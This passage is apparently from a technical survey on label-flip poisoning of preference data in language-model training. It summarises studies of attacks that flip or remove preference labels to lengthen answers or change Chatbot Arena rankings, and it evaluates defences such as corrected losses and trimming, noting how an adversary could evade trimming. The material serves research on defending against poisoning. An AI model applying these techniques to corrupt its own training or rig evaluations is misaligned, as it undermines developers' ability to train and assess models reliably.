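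In simulations, Kusaka and colleagues could reduce the number of label flips an attack needed once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. They then took an existing attack that makes language models write longer answers by flipping 5% of the labels, and looked for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. On models with between 3,072 and 5,120 features, they needed 8% to 13% fewer flips with 73,907 comparisons and 20% to 30% fewer with 160,800. They found no reduction on a dataset with fewer training comparisons than features.

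Flipping fewer labels weakened the attack on the largest dataset. The original attack made one model's answers 55% longer, while the version with fewer flips made them only 27% longer. The theory lets the attacker change the probability of each label by any amount, but in practice the attacker can only flip a label or leave it alone. The theory also assumes fixed features, whereas DPO trains the whole model. If training can change the features, the minimum number of flips could be much lower.

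Even with the largest saving, the attack needs 3.5% of the labels, more than ten times the 0.3% in the poisoning experiment. This is probably because Kusaka and colleagues' attacker has to reproduce one exact reward function, while an attacker who only wants to promote one response can use any reward function that scores it highly.

They also proved that extra features never reduce the number of flips needed to reach a given target reward. This is compatible with the earlier bounds, in which more features meant more damage from the same number of flips, because those bounds allow the adversary to choose the target. Extra features create new targets, some of which may be both harmful and reachable with few flips.

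### Public rankings

The Bradley–Terry model also produces the public rankings on Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for small sets of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first, then refitted the rankings to confirm each change.

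| Ranking | Comparisons | Removals that change the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judges | 49,938 | 9 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 |

In the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have strongly negative margins, so each has nearly the greatest influence a single label can have. MT-bench may be more robust because expert annotators judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions.

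Attackers can also change rankings by adding votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred new ones could improve a model's rank. By contrast, Huang and colleagues cite a study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

These results show how easily an adversary can change a ranking, but they are weaker evidence of how much reward would be lost. The top two models on Chatbot Arena were almost tied, so their order was easy to reverse, and a policy trained on the same scores would lose little reward if they swapped places.

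### Defences under the same flips

Most published tests of robust preference training on language models flip labels only at random, so they don't check worst-case guarantees. A method may do well when 40% of labels are flipped at random and still fail when an adversary chooses which 0.3% to flip.

Corrected losses perform better than hedged ones under random flips, as the theory predicts. In Luo and colleagues' language-model experiment, label smoothing, a close relative of the hedged loss, won 43.9% of comparisons at ε = 0.1 and 29.9% at ε = 0.3. Ordinary DPO and the corrected loss both won more at each value of ε.

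The simulations also included flips that depended on an irrelevant feature, which are systematic but not adversarial. The table averages over flip rates from 10% to 40%. The error is the distance between the estimated and true weights, as a fraction of the true weights' size. The angle shows how far the direction of the estimated weights is from that of the true weights.

| Method | Random flips: error | Random flips: angle | Feature-dependent flips: error | Feature-dependent flips: angle |
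|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.63 | 22° | 0.67 | 34° |
| Corrected loss | 0.41 | 22° | 0.56 | 34° |
| Trimming | 0.41 | 22° | 0.56 | 33° |
| RW-DPO | 0.38 | 22° | 0.53 | 32° |
| DPO on correct labels | 0.16 | 9° | 0.17 | 9° |

The systematic flips added 12 degrees to DPO's error in direction, and the best method removed only 2 degrees of that. The robust methods mostly corrected the size of the weights, which can't undo a bias toward the wrong feature.

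Wu and colleagues tried three defences against the poisoning attack on 0.3% of labels: dropping the labels with the highest loss, removing comparisons with unusual features, and a method that adds random noise to the labels. None made a significant difference for the language model. Dropping high-loss labels probably failed because the reward model had already learned the false preference, so the flipped labels had low loss. The random-noise method helped with two of the three simulated robots.

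Jian and Yang's experiment, described earlier, is one of the few that tested hedged and corrected losses against both random and targeted flips. The corrected loss did best against random flips, and the hedged method, TPO, did best against the heavier targeted attacks.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) tests a new form of trimming against targeted flips. It uses a linear policy and 160,000 comparisons, 30% of them flipped, and measures how far each learned policy is from the one DPO learns on clean labels.

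Their defence drops the comparisons whose two responses have features furthest apart, since this distance determines how far a flip can move the gradient. The distance doesn't depend on the labels, so flipping labels can't change which comparisons the defence drops.

When the attacker flipped the labels with the highest scores, trimming reduced the distance from the clean policy from 0.155 to 0.018. This test is ideal for the defence, because the attacker flips the same comparisons that the defence removes, and the defence is told how many there are. Against the attack with a chosen target, Yang and colleagues combined trimming with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The distance was 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone, so trimming added little.

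Their worst-case theorem doesn't favour trimming either. Let T be the total score of the αn highest-scoring comparisons, and g the highest score among the rest. If an adversary flips a fraction α of the labels, the average gradient in ordinary DPO is off by at most T/n. The corresponding general bound for trimming is

T/n + αg + αg/(1 − α),

which is never smaller. The extra terms arise because trimming also discards honest labels, and the adversary can flip some of those that remain. If every comparison has a score of 1 and α is 30%, the bounds are 0.3 for DPO and 1.03 for trimming. Trimming can still do better in practice if the comparisons it drops resemble the rest.

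None of these targeted attacks was a worst case, because the attacker chose the flips without considering the defence. An attacker who expected trimming by feature distance could flip comparisons just below the trimming threshold.

Yang and colleagues also tried smaller attacks on three datasets. With 20% to 30% of labels flipped, trimming with a penalty kept the policy closer to the clean one than ordinary DPO did. With fewer flips, the defence could move the policy further from the clean one than the attack did.
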